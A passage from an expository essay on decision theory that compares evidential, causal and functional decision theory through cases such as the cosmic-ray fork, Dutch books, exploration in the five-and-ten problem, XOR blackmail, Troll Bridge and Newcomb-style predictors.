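A similar case comes up in the comments on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post by Abram Demski on the forum LessWrong. An agent can go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10. A ray hit costs it 1,000. Demski suggests a chance of one in a million for the ray, and one in a billion that the agent goes right as a deliberate experiment. Suppose that a ray always sends the agent right. If r is the chance of a ray and s is the chance of going right for any other reason, then

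EU_e(right) = −10 − 1,000 · r / (r + s)

With r at one in a million and s at one in a billion, rays cause 99.9% of right turns, and going right is worth about −1,009. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it is worth about −10, because going right doesn't cause rays. Both theories still recommend going left.

If going right is worth +10 instead of −10, CDT recommends going right. EDT values it at 10 − 999 = −989 and still recommends going left. The EDT agent goes left, as it expected to, and almost all the right turns it does make are due to rays. Nothing it observes will show that its belief was a mistake.

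### How sure must the agent be?

This happens only if the agent starts with an extreme belief. With the reward of +10, going right is better than going left if r / (r + s) is below 1/100, that is, if s is more than 99 times r. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, EDT recommends going right as long as the agent's credence that it will go right for some other reason, such as choosing to, is above about one in 10,000. Eve's threshold is lower. With the same chance of a ray, she will take the $100 unless her credence that she will decide to take it is below about nine in a million.

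An agent that starts out undecided is safe. If it thinks it is equally likely to choose left or right, a ray causes only about two in a million of its right turns, and going right is worth about 9.998. This makes the agent more confident that it will go right on purpose, which makes a ray an even less likely cause of a right turn.

But an agent could form the extreme belief from evidence. Suppose a robot has passed the same fork ten million times, when going right was worth −10. Its log shows about ten right turns, nearly all caused by rays. Overnight, someone adds a reward on the right-hand path that makes going right worth +10. If the robot relies on its log, it will expect to go left again and will treat a right turn as a sign of damage.

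### Are the robot's credences to blame?

A commenter on Demski's post argues that the agent's credences are at fault in such cases, not EDT. This is convincing if the agent firmly expects to go left and then goes right on purpose, because its expectation was wrong. It is also partly convincing for the robot, whose right turns coincided with ray hits only because it had no good reason to go right. Now that it has one, the log is poor evidence that a right turn means a ray hit.

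Suppose the robot stops relying on the log and tries to work out what it will do, knowing that it follows EDT. If it predicts that it will go left, then a right turn would be a sign of damage, and EDT recommends going left. If it predicts that it will go right, then a right turn is no sign of damage, and EDT recommends going right. Both predictions are consistent, and either would turn out to be correct, so we can't call the robot's belief that it will go left inaccurate. We can only say that the robot would have been better off believing that it would go right.

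The commenter accepts that EDT makes the agent's beliefs depend on themselves in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that EDT doesn't explain how an agent should arrive at consistent beliefs about its own actions. They cite the philosopher James Joyce's argument that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if it gives good results only when someone else has picked out the best action and convinced the agent that it will take it. This objection seems too strong for the cosmic-ray case, since an undecided agent finds the right answer without help. But an agent that has the bad belief can't escape it using EDT alone. It could occasionally go right as an experiment, but it would have to do so far more often than one time in a billion.

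### Holding the ray fixed

CDT avoids the trap by keeping the chance of a ray the same for both actions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine telling a CDT agent that, purely as a matter of statistics, it takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it. The agent ignores the warning and takes the $100, which makes the warning false. An agent that follows their own proposal, functional decision theory, also takes the $100. It treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

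This seems the right way to choose. The check-up costs $1,000 whatever Eve takes, and she can't prevent a ray by refusing the $100. After the choice, though, the correlation is useful again. If the robot decided to go left and finds itself going right, it should suspect a fault and have its hardware checked. CDT allows this, because it only evaluates actions, and the robot can still conditionalise on what it has done. But the robot then uses one probability for a ray while choosing and another afterwards, and Demski's Dutch book exploits the difference.

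### Would the agent notice the damage?

Defenders of EDT have another answer, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed for a different problem. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer. Smoking is harmless but is a sign of the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend giving it up. Eells's reply, known as the tickle defence, is that the lesion affects a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, she has already noticed her craving, or "tickle". Suppose the craving makes her 90% confident that she has the lesion. She will be 90% confident whether she smokes or not, so smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion. Since she enjoys smoking, EDT then recommends it.

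How well this defence works for cosmic rays depends on what the ray damages. It succeeds if any damage would be a flipped bit in the robot's stored utilities and the robot can compare those utilities with its records. Suppose the robot is drawn to the right-hand path. If its records list the path as worth −10, the robot learns of the damage before it acts, so the repair bill is the same for both actions and should not affect its choice. If the records instead list a reward of +10 and the robot's calculation checks out, it can explain the attraction without assuming a malfunction.

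The ray might instead strike after the robot has decided and jerk its wheels to the right. There is no tickle to notice, because nothing went wrong with the robot's deliberation. Hedden's remedy of treating the robot's decisions as its options works better here. A ray that strikes later is no more likely after a decision to go right than after a decision to go left, so deciding to go right is worth almost exactly 10. But this requires the robot to have some credence that it will decide to go right. If it is certain that it will decide to go left, calculating the value of deciding to go right again requires dividing by zero.

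The hardest case is a ray that corrupts both the robot's reasoning and its ability to check that reasoning. The robot would then be in the same position as the logician who feels clear-headed whether or not the coffee was drugged. The tickle defence assumes that agents know their own beliefs and desires, but Isaacs and Levinstein argued that agents may not always know them.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a more recent version of the defence, in which deliberation gradually removes the correlation. Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small loss, while Death tries to be wherever she will be. As she deliberates, her credences about her own choice and about Death's location change together, until learning her choice would give her no new evidence about where Death is. She ends up with a 0.474 probability of fleeing, at which point staying and fleeing are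 equally good. If a cosmic ray with a one-in-a-million chance of striking always made her flee, it would explain only about two in a million of her departures, so a malfunction would hardly matter to her. The cosmic-ray problem arises only when deliberation, or the lack of it, leaves one action with almost no probability.

### A blackmailer's letter

In other cases, self-knowledge doesn't help an EDT agent at all. In one from Yudkowsky and Soares, Eve has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer who can predict her behaviour finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay.

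Eve receives the letter. Given that she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. Given that she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT recommends paying, even though paying has no effect on termites. The comparison stays the same even if Eve knows all her beliefs and desires, and even if she knows that she is going to pay. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to stop her from paying is to reduce her probability of paying to zero, so that she never considers it.

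A physical agent can easily lose that protection. Suppose Eve is sure that she will refuse, except for a one-in-a-trillion chance that a malfunction will make her pay, and suppose the blackmailer can foresee malfunctions too. Then paying has a positive probability, and given that she pays, she has no termites, so EDT again recommends paying. Here the tiny chance of error makes a bad action look good, the reverse of its effect in the cosmic-ray problem.

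### Should agents predict their own choices?

The trap depends on the robot's belief that it will almost certainly go left. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn have argued that an agent should have no credences about which action it will take while it is deliberating. If they are right, the cosmic-ray problem does not arise.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets to argue that agents should not assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Suppose an agent prefers going left to going right, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $100 if it goes left. At any price below $100, the agent profits by buying the ticket and going left. If its credence is the highest price it would pay, as a fraction of the payout, its credence that it will go left is 1. But if it is absolutely certain that it will go left, going right isn't a real possibility for it, and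 so isn't an option. The same argument would remove every option except the best ones, leaving a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

Levi thinks an agent's probabilities for its own options are useless for deliberation if the agent can't use them to calculate expected values, and Spohn agrees. Levi doesn't claim that these probabilities are incoherent. He also allows an agent to predict its own behaviour when it can't control that behaviour at the time. So the robot may still have a credence that a ray will send it right, because being sent right by a ray is not one of its options.

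In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz objects to the argument about bets. Someone who doubts that they will go left even after buying the ticket should be wary of paying the full $100, since they could lose money but could not make any. Levi replies that his example rules out this doubt. If going left is an option, he says, the agent must be certain that choosing to go left will result in its going left.

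No physical agent can rely on what Pollock calls action omnipotence, the assumption that it will do whatever it decides to do. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a ray will send the agent right after it has decided to go left. Then its credence that it will go left should be 0.999999, and a ticket that pays $100 if it goes left is worth $99.9999. Levi's argument may still work if the options are decisions and the agent has full control over them, but Schwarz found that such control is hard to guarantee in a physical agent.

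Hájek replies to Levi and Spohn in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejecting the arguments from agency, from bets and from the worry that rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. He adds that if deliberating agents have no credences about their options, there are gaps in their beliefs every time they make a decision. Such gaps would cause trouble for the usual definition of conditional probability, for conditionalisation and for decision theory. The problem is especially clear for EDT, because an agent without probabilities for its options has no conditional credences with which to evaluate any of them, not just the ones it is sure to reject.

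EDT could survive this by treating conditional credences as basic instead of defining them by a fraction. But then something else must determine the robot's credence in a ray hit given that it goes right. Some philosophers hold that deliberating agents should not treat their acts as evidence about the past. On that view, the credence stays at one in a million, and EDT agrees with CDT. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, calls this requirement implausible and unmotivated, as does Arif Ahmed, whose book he is discussing. A gambling addict's knowledge that she has often given in before is evidence that she will give in again, but it gives her no reason to. Similarly, the robot can accept that a ray would make a right turn likely without counting this for or against going right.

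Part of the dispute may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the answer often depends on what terms such as "credence" and "prediction" mean. In the philosopher Frank Ramsey's model, a credence is simply a disposition to bet, and agents can't have credences about the choice they are making, but it is easy to extend the model so that they can. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests a weaker claim, that agents who are free to choose can't *always* be predictable, even to someone who knows everything about them. This weaker claim isn't enough for the cosmic-ray problem, because the robot only has to be predictable at this fork.

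### A Dutch book against causal decision theory

Demski argues that CDT has a problem of its own whenever its expectations differ from EDT's. His main example is a man who knows that Death is good at predicting whether he will stay in Damascus or run. Demski says that under CDT, the man picks each option with a probability of 50% and expects a 50% chance of survival.

As he chooses, a bookmaker offers him a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. On the causal theory this is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes it. Once he has acted, but before he learns anything else, he takes account of Death's skill and sees no chance of survival. The bookmaker now offers him 0.5 units if he agrees to pay 3 should he survive, and he accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so whether he lives or dies he has paid 1 and received 0.5, a loss of half a unit.

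He can foresee this and will still take the side bet, because the bookmaker will make the later offer in any case. In the previous section, Christensen excused a robot whose credence was going to be corrupted by a power surge. This man is harder to excuse, because nothing has damaged his beliefs. Demski concludes that an agent's causal expectations should match its evidential ones, at least for actions with a positive probability. He isn't sure how much weight this kind of argument deserves, and he has since replaced it with a more careful version.

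Other writers have reached similar results. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book over time. Schwarz discusses an example of Ahmed's in which pressing a button costs you $1 if a reliable predictor expected you to press it and gains you $1 if he didn't. You can then bet on the prediction, winning 50 cents if it was accurate and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If you press and then bet, you lose 50 cents either way. CDT seems to recommend this if you are more than 50% confident that he expected you to press.

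Schwarz replies that you should not keep this confidence after deliberating. If you settle on not pressing, you will become confident that the predictor foresaw it, and you can expect to win 50 cents on the bet. Pressing may also be stable, but it is worse, and he prefers a form of CDT that selects the best stable decision. Eve could use the same idea. Both of her predictions about herself are stable under EDT, so a rule that selected the better one would have her take the $100.

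### Betting on a cosmic ray

It is harder to construct a Dutch book for the cosmic-ray problem. Diffractor, the commenter who proposed it, returns to the version in which going right is worth −10. Suppose the bookmaker charges the agent 1 unit for a bet that pays 12 if it goes right without a ray hit. Going right on purpose then yields −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, while going left yields −1. The bet gives the agent a good reason to go right, so a right turn is no longer a sign of a ray, and the bookmaker can't profit from the difference between the theories.

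Demski's answer is to keep the bets too small to affect the choice, though he admits that this may not always be enough. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker sells it a ticket for a millionth of a unit that pays 2 units if it goes right because of a ray. The chance of this is one in a million, so the ticket is worth two millionths and the agent buys it. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers a tenth of a millionth to buy the ticket back. The agent is about to go left, and on the causal theory the ticket is worthless if it goes left, so it sells. In millionths of a unit, the results are:

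| | No ray, agent goes left | Ray, agent goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the ticket | −1 | −1 |
| Selling it back | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| What the ticket pays the agent | 0 | +2,000,000 |
| What the agent owes the bookmaker | 0 | −2,000,000 |
| Total | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The loss is tiny because the action is so unlikely. Demski notes that, for a given disagreement between the two theories, the possible loss is proportional to the action's probability. An agent certain it would never malfunction would pay nothing for the ticket and lose nothing, so the argument works only against an agent that admits it might malfunction.

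Even then, the agent should sell only if it ignores what could happen between its decision and its action. If, after it decides to go left, a ray can still send it to the right, the ticket is worth two millionths until the agent has gone left. An agent whose options are decisions will therefore refuse to sell the ticket for a tenth of a millionth. CDT and EDT then agree about the ticket, and the bookmaker makes no profit.

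If the ray corrupts the decision itself, selling may be sensible. An agent that has decided to go left now knows that no ray has hit it, so its ticket is worthless. It loses 0.9 millionths of a unit by buying the ticket and then selling it, but a damaged agent that decides to go right may keep its ticket and collect 2 units. If the damaged agent always keeps it, the policy of buying the ticket and selling it only after deciding to go left gains 1.1 millionths of a unit on average. The bookmaker can be sure of a profit only if the damaged agent sells its ticket too.

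## Do deliberate random errors give an agent sound beliefs about actions it never takes?

The robot that always goes left can keep a false belief about going right, because it never goes right on purpose to find out. Its designer could make it go right occasionally, at random. Computer scientists call this exploration, which means that the agent deliberately takes each available action with at least a small fixed probability. An exploring agent errs on purpose, because it sometimes takes an action it considers worse. These errors can correct the false belief, but only if nothing else in the world responds to them in a way that preserves it.

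### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and is certain that it will take the $5, so its credences conditional on taking the $10 are undefined. Whatever credences it uses instead might imply that taking the $10 would get it nothing, in which case it takes the $5, as it predicted. Eve ended up with $1 in a similar way, but she never considered the $100, while this agent considers the $10 and is wrong about what taking it would yield.

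Learning may not remove the false belief. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes an agent that faces this choice every day and gets its credences from logical induction, the imaginary market described earlier. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money. It makes conditional bets, which are void if their condition doesn't come true. Its bets push the expected value of taking the $5 to $5, which is correct, and the expected value of taking the $10 to $0. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the $5 were accurate and its bets about the $10 are void. The next day the trader has as much money as before and can do the same again. Other traders can't profit from the mistake, because their bets about the $10 are void too.

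Sam Eisenstat, commenting on Garrabrant's post, points out that an agent could avoid the problem in this simple version by proving what each bill is worth. The example represents harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what an action would lead to and has to learn from experience.

### Making the agent explore

Garrabrant considers a rule that makes the agent take a bill whenever its credence that it will take that bill is below some small number ε. Otherwise, the agent takes whichever bill has the higher expected value. Each time the agent explores by taking the $10, the trader's bets about the $10 take effect and the trader loses money. The agent eventually learns to take the $10 in all but a fraction ε of the rounds.

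The agent has to actually explore. Another commenter asked whether it would be enough for the market to start with a credence of at least ε in each action. Eisenstat replied that it wouldn't, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. But the agent doesn't have to do all the exploring itself, because it can learn from simpler versions of itself that faced the same choice earlier.

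Exploration can be disastrous. *Musings on Exploration*, a post that argues against building it into agents, gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward near the ground. If a robot takes a fatal action with probability one in a thousand at each decision, its chance of surviving 10,000 decisions is about one in 22,000. Exploring less and less often may only delay the disaster. A robot that explores with probability 1/n at its nth decision will explore about 14 times on average in its first million decisions, and the expected total grows without limit. If the probability is 1/n², the expected total is less than two, but a rich trader might outlast so few explorations.

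Rare exploration also gives poor estimates. A conditional credence is a fraction, so a small denominator magnifies any error in the numerator. Suppose an agent takes the $10 bill one time in 100,000. If its credence that it will take the bill and the bill is genuine is off by one in a million, its credence that the bill is genuine, given that it takes it, is off by ten percentage points.

### When it matters why the agent acted

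Garrabrant's more basic objection is that an action taken because the exploration rule requires it may have different results from the same action taken because it is best. Suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the market's credence that it will take the $5. If it takes the $5 in 99% of rounds, that credence is 0.99, and it gets $5 + $99 = $104 in each of those rounds. When it explores by taking the $10, it gets $10 + $99 = $109, because the market can't predict when it will explore and the credence is still 0.99. The agent learns that taking the $10 is worth $5 more, so it switches to the $10. The market's credence that it will take the $5 then falls to 0.01, and the agent gets only $10 + $1 = $11.

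The agent's observations were all accurate, but they showed what happens when it takes the $10 unexpectedly, and it needed to know what happens when it takes the $10 regularly. For the same reason, an exploring agent can learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a player who tries to imitate it. The other player doesn't foresee the random defections, so they look profitable.

### Letting the errors shrink to zero

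An agent could imagine making random errors instead of actually making them. It supposes that it takes every action with a probability of at least ε, calculates each action's value under that assumption, and lets ε shrink to zero, as Selten did with trembles. In the five-and-ten problem, taking the $10 is worth $10 for every ε above zero, so its value in the limit is also $10, and the agent can take the $10 every time.

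In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) calls the problem of conditioning on the impossible an important argument for CDT. A defender of EDT can again reply that real machines are noisy. For an idealised machine, they can take the limit as the noise goes to zero, and the answer seems unlikely to depend on the kind of noise.

But sometimes it does. Suppose a robot guards a vault that it never opens. Opening the vault gains 20 units of utility if the air outside is dry and loses 80 if it is damp, and leaving it shut is worth 0. The air is damp one day in ten, and the robot can't tell which days those are. If its errors come from a random number generator that has nothing to do with the weather, opening the vault is no sign of damp, and its value is

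0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−80) = 10

Now suppose the errors come from the robot's wiring, which short-circuits ten times as often in damp air. If the robot opens the vault, the chance that the air is damp is 10/19, or about 53%, so opening is worth about −32.6. Neither this value nor the earlier one depends on how rare the errors are, so the two still differ as the error rate approaches zero. EDT therefore recommends opening the vault when the random errors are deliberate and leaving it shut when they come from the wiring.

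Opening the vault is the better choice because it doesn't make the air damp, so the noise in real machines doesn't help EDT here. That noise often comes from damp, heat or radiation, which may also affect things the robot cares about. The robot needs to imagine noise that is independent of those things, which requires it to already know something about causes. Demski raises this difficulty in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, asking how EDT would know "in what way to add this uncertainty".

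### Taylor's conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor noticed that the false belief in the five-and-ten problem is extremely unstable, because the agent's conditional expectations become correct as soon as it assigns any positive probability to taking the $10. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, she uses this to construct a version of EDT that always takes the $10.

Her agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The agent asks which action would give it the better chance of winning, and takes that action. The oracle's answers affect what the agent does and must also be accurate about it. An ordinary oracle could meet this requirement and still leave the agent taking the $5, because any answer about an action the agent has zero probability of taking counts as accurate.

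Taylor therefore makes the answers random. She starts with distributions that give every possible combination of answers a positive probability. Some combinations lead the agent to take the $5 and others the $10, so both actions have positive probability and an accurate answer has to favour the $10. She then accepts only distributions that are limits of these as the answers become accurate about themselves. The agent takes the $10 with certainty in every distribution Taylor accepts, and Taylor proves that at least one such distribution always exists.

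Deliberate random errors ensure that the agent has conditional credences for every action, but not that those credences are sensible. The construction lets an agent behave insanely with a tiny probability. If the agent also takes some action with only a tiny probability, insane behaviour may account for most of the cases in which it takes that action.

For example, suppose the agent can take $5 now or enter a second room, where it can take $10 or nothing. In the distributions that approach the limit, it enters the room very rarely, and nine times in ten the strange answers that sent it in also make it take nothing. Entering is then worth $1 on average, so the agent takes the $5. In the limit, the agent would take the $10 if it found itself in the second room, so it would have made $5 more by going in. Taylor first thought her construction avoided this kind of problem in choices with several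 steps, but she later added a note that it sometimes doesn't.

### When randomising makes EDT and CDT agree

EDT and CDT can disagree when an action is evidence about something that influenced it. In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski gives conditions that remove this evidence, assuming that both theories use the same causal model. The agent must take every action with probability at least ε and know the probabilities it has settled on. Only those probabilities may influence which action it takes.

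Suppose the robot knows that it will open the vault on 1% of days, and a random bit unconnected to the weather picks the days. If it opens the vault, it learns only how the bit came out. Its credence that the air is damp stays at 10%, so opening is worth 10 under both EDT and CDT. Both theories also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but can't foresee the random bit, because taking one box is then no longer a sign that the million is there.

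EDT and CDT can still disagree in several ways. If the agent doesn't explore, EDT may again assign no value to some actions, while CDT still does. An agent may also not know the probabilities of its own actions. Suppose half of all robots of one model have a fault that makes them explore 10% of the time instead of 1%. A robot that finds itself exploring should become 91% confident that it has the fault. If the fault is expensive to repair, EDT and CDT disagree as they did about cosmic rays.

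The environment might also depend on the random bit. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem can foresee the bit, taking one box is again evidence that the opaque box contains the million, so EDT recommends taking one box while CDT recommends taking both. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski (2018) rules this out by assumption, but he considers that assumption the hardest of his to accept.

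### XOR blackmail

The blackmailer's letter to Eve breaks the same condition less obviously. Decision theorists call her problem XOR blackmail, after the "exclusive or" of logic, because the letter arrives only if she either has termites or would pay, but not both. Suppose the chance of termites is 0.1%. Eve lets a random bit decide whether to pay, with a 1% chance of paying, and the blackmailer can foresee the bit.

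| Termites | Random bit | Probability | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Pay | 0.00999 | Yes |
| No | Refuse | 0.98901 | No |
| Yes | Pay | 0.00001 | No |
| Yes | Refuse | 0.00099 | Yes |

Before any letter arrives, the bit is independent of the termites. Once Eve has a letter, only two rows are possible, and in them she pays exactly when she has no termites. So EDT still recommends paying, even though Eve knows her own probabilities. CDT keeps the chance of termites at about 9% whatever she does, so it recommends refusing.

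Demski became much less optimistic about his approach because of this case. He also notes that experience need not settle the dispute, because agents following either theory can correctly predict their results. An agent that always pays gets letters only when it has no termites and loses $1,000 each time, as it expects, while one that always refuses gets letters only when it has termites. Yet the agent that pays is worse off on average, because it gets a letter in 999 cases out of 1,000 and so loses an average of $999. Its payments don't prevent any termites. Demski's Dutch book can't expose its mistake either, because the agent never refuses.

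Exploration can even lead Eve to refuse for an absurd reason, which is that she is nearly certain she would pay. Suppose she faces the problem repeatedly and follows a rule to do whatever she is nearly certain she won't do. If termites are much rarer than her exploration, most of her letters arrive when she is going to pay, so she becomes more and more confident that she pays when she gets a letter. Once her confidence is above 1 − ε, the rule makes her refuse. The blackmailer foresees this and doesn't write, so she usually keeps her money.

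### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post on results by Eisenstat, describes an agent whose reasoning leads it to reject a safe action. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10.

The agent maximises expected utility, except that it takes any action to which it assigns probability zero. Decision theorists call this the chicken rule, and it prevents the agent from proving that it won't take an action, provided its logic is consistent. The troll counts the chicken rule as a bad reason to cross, but the bridge is safe if the agent crosses because it expects to gain 10.

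Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent can prove B. It is then certain that crossing is worth −10, so it won't cross to maximise expected utility.
2. If it crosses anyway, it must be because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, so B is true.

This shows that if the agent can prove B, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove such a conditional about its own proofs can also prove B. The agent therefore proves B and does not cross the bridge. It would stay off the bridge even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up.

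The argument also works if the agent explores at random and the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores. An agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and never cross again.

One commenter finds the reasoning sane, because an agent that crossed after proving B would have to be inconsistent. The post's author replies that chess players have to work out what a move leads to before they can call it insane. Otherwise they might avoid a good move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because they always avoid it. The reply seems right, and Eve's reasoning in the cosmic-ray problem was similarly circular.

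*Musings on Exploration* objects that Troll Bridge is an unfair test, because it punishes randomised trials, which agents need in order to learn what causes what. This is a good defence of an agent that learns only from experience. If every experiment ends in an explosion, the agent has good reason not to cross. But such an agent will cross if it starts out confident enough, and will then find that crossing is safe. Eisenstat's agent refuses to cross whatever credences it starts with, so the unfairness of the test doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

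In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests that an agent should not calculate an action's value by adding "I do this" to what it already knows. Its estimates should match its conditional expectations in real situations but could differ from them in merely hypothetical ones. An agent that had proved B could then still value crossing at 10, so the first step of the argument would fail. Demski has not yet constructed a theory that works this way.

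### Errors on purpose and by accident

An error that the agent imposes on itself can work like a randomised trial, but only if the agent knows what caused it. Suppose the vault robot has logged 200 openings. Its random number generator ordered half of them, with an average value of about 10, and short circuits caused the other half, with an average of about −32.6. If the log doesn't record the causes, the robot will see an overall average of about −11.3 and keep the vault shut. If the log does record them, the robot can ignore the short circuits and learn that opening is worthwhile.

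The random openings are a good guide to what would happen if the robot chose to open the vault, because the vault doesn't respond to the robot's reasons for opening it. The market, the blackmailer and the troll all respond to why the agent acts or to what it is going to do, so the agent can draw false conclusions from its random actions even if its random number generator is perfect.

Demski now rejects forced exploration because an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world if it had one. He thinks an agent should instead try an action when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the losses from trying it. Such an experiment isn't an error, but it doesn't guarantee sound beliefs either. *Musings on Exploration* cites work by Leike and Hutter on an agent that starts out convinced that any departure from a fixed course leads to hell. That agent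 never considers an experiment worthwhile, so it never discovers its mistake. The post suggests that a new agent should ask a human before doing anything that might be an irreversible trap.

Later, the agent can often look for evidence elsewhere. With a humidity sensor, the vault robot could open the vault only on dry days and gain an average of 18 units a day, without opening it at random.

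## How should an agent choose in a situation that arises only when something has gone wrong?

Some situations arise only because of an error. In the centipede game, Bob gets to move only if Ann has failed to stop. When an agent faces a predictor, how it chooses affects which situations it meets, and it may meet some of them only if an error occurs. Decision theorists disagree about whether it should then take the act that is best from that point on or the act that it would have been best to plan in advance.

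### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, described earlier, in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares call the open box with the $1,000 box A, and the closed box, which may hold $1,000,000, box B. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take only box B, as EDT recommends, average $990,000. Agents who take both boxes average $11,000. CDT still recommends taking both, because the agent can't change what is in box B.

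In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has filled box B only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees that both are full, CDT still recommends taking both. So does EDT, because the agent already knows that the million is there. But agents who would take both boxes usually find box B empty, and they average only $11,000. An EDT agent would therefore do much better if it couldn't see into box B.

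Functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, recommends leaving the $1,000 in both versions. An FDT agent assumes that the predictor made her forecast by computing the same mathematical function that produces the agent's own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly will too, though a cosmic ray might have hit one of them. An FDT agent considers what would follow if the function had a different output, so it imagines the forecast changing along with its choice. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that anyone who accepts this link between agent and predictor must agree that taking one box is right.

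Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an agent should simply act as it would have bound itself to act. If CDT and EDT agents knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes, they would bind themselves to take only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a case of Derek Parfit's, in which a driver offers to rescue a hitchhiker who is dying in the desert, for $1,000 payable in town. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. A hitchhiker who would see no reason to pay once he was safe can't honestly promise to, so she leaves him there. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both transparent boxes themselves, even though, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the two problems have the same structure.

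### Impossible or merely rare?

Suppose an agent would take both boxes if it saw that both were full. If the predictor never errs, the agent never sees this, but if she errs one time in a hundred, it occasionally does. Some people object that perfect prediction is physically impossible. An agent could stop a stopwatch at the next click of a Geiger counter, then take both boxes if the tenths digit is even and one box if it is odd. According to quantum mechanics, nobody can predict that digit.

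The usual reply is that Newcomb's problem is an idealisation, like the frictionless pulleys in physics exercises, and that we should solve the simple problem before adding complications, but this complication is easy to add. In Nozick's original version, the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to choose at random. She could instead fill it with probability q, the agent's own probability of taking one box. The agent's expected payoff is then q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which is highest when q is 1, so the agent gains nothing by randomising.

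The problem doesn't require a perfect predictor, though the objection is right that nobody can predict a physical agent perfectly. When box B is opaque, agents who take one box do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

A small error rate matters more for another argument for FDT. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) is an exchange published by MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In it, Soares points out that a deterministic program considers several options but can only ever choose one, and the others turn out to have been impossible. He thinks a decision procedure is meant to ensure that the bad outcomes are among the impossible ones.

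This can work even for situations the agent never meets. To forecast how the agent would respond to a situation, the predictor has to imagine the agent in it before knowing whether it can arise. If the agent's response would contradict the forecast, an accurate predictor can't put the agent there. Soares says that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient". For example, if Eve would refuse to pay the honest blackmailer, she can't receive his letter unless she has termites.

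Soares says that the argument from the blackmail problem still holds if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, and this is correct if we compare average results. But with a fallible predictor, the agent's response no longer makes the situation impossible, so an agent will occasionally face a situation that its policy was supposed to prevent and have to bear the consequences of that policy.

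### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill describes such a case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes Left. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb there. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face a predictor again, so its choice can't affect its reputation.

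In MacAskill's version, the predictor simulates the agent and leaves a note with her prediction. One commenter asks what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, its choice tells her nothing about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and the agent can safely plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) avoids this problem by having the predictor forecast what the agent will do on seeing a bomb in Left. Let L be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. The possible results are:

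| Plan on seeing a bomb | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, loses nothing | Bomb, loses L |
| Take Right | Bomb, loses $100 | No bomb, loses nothing |

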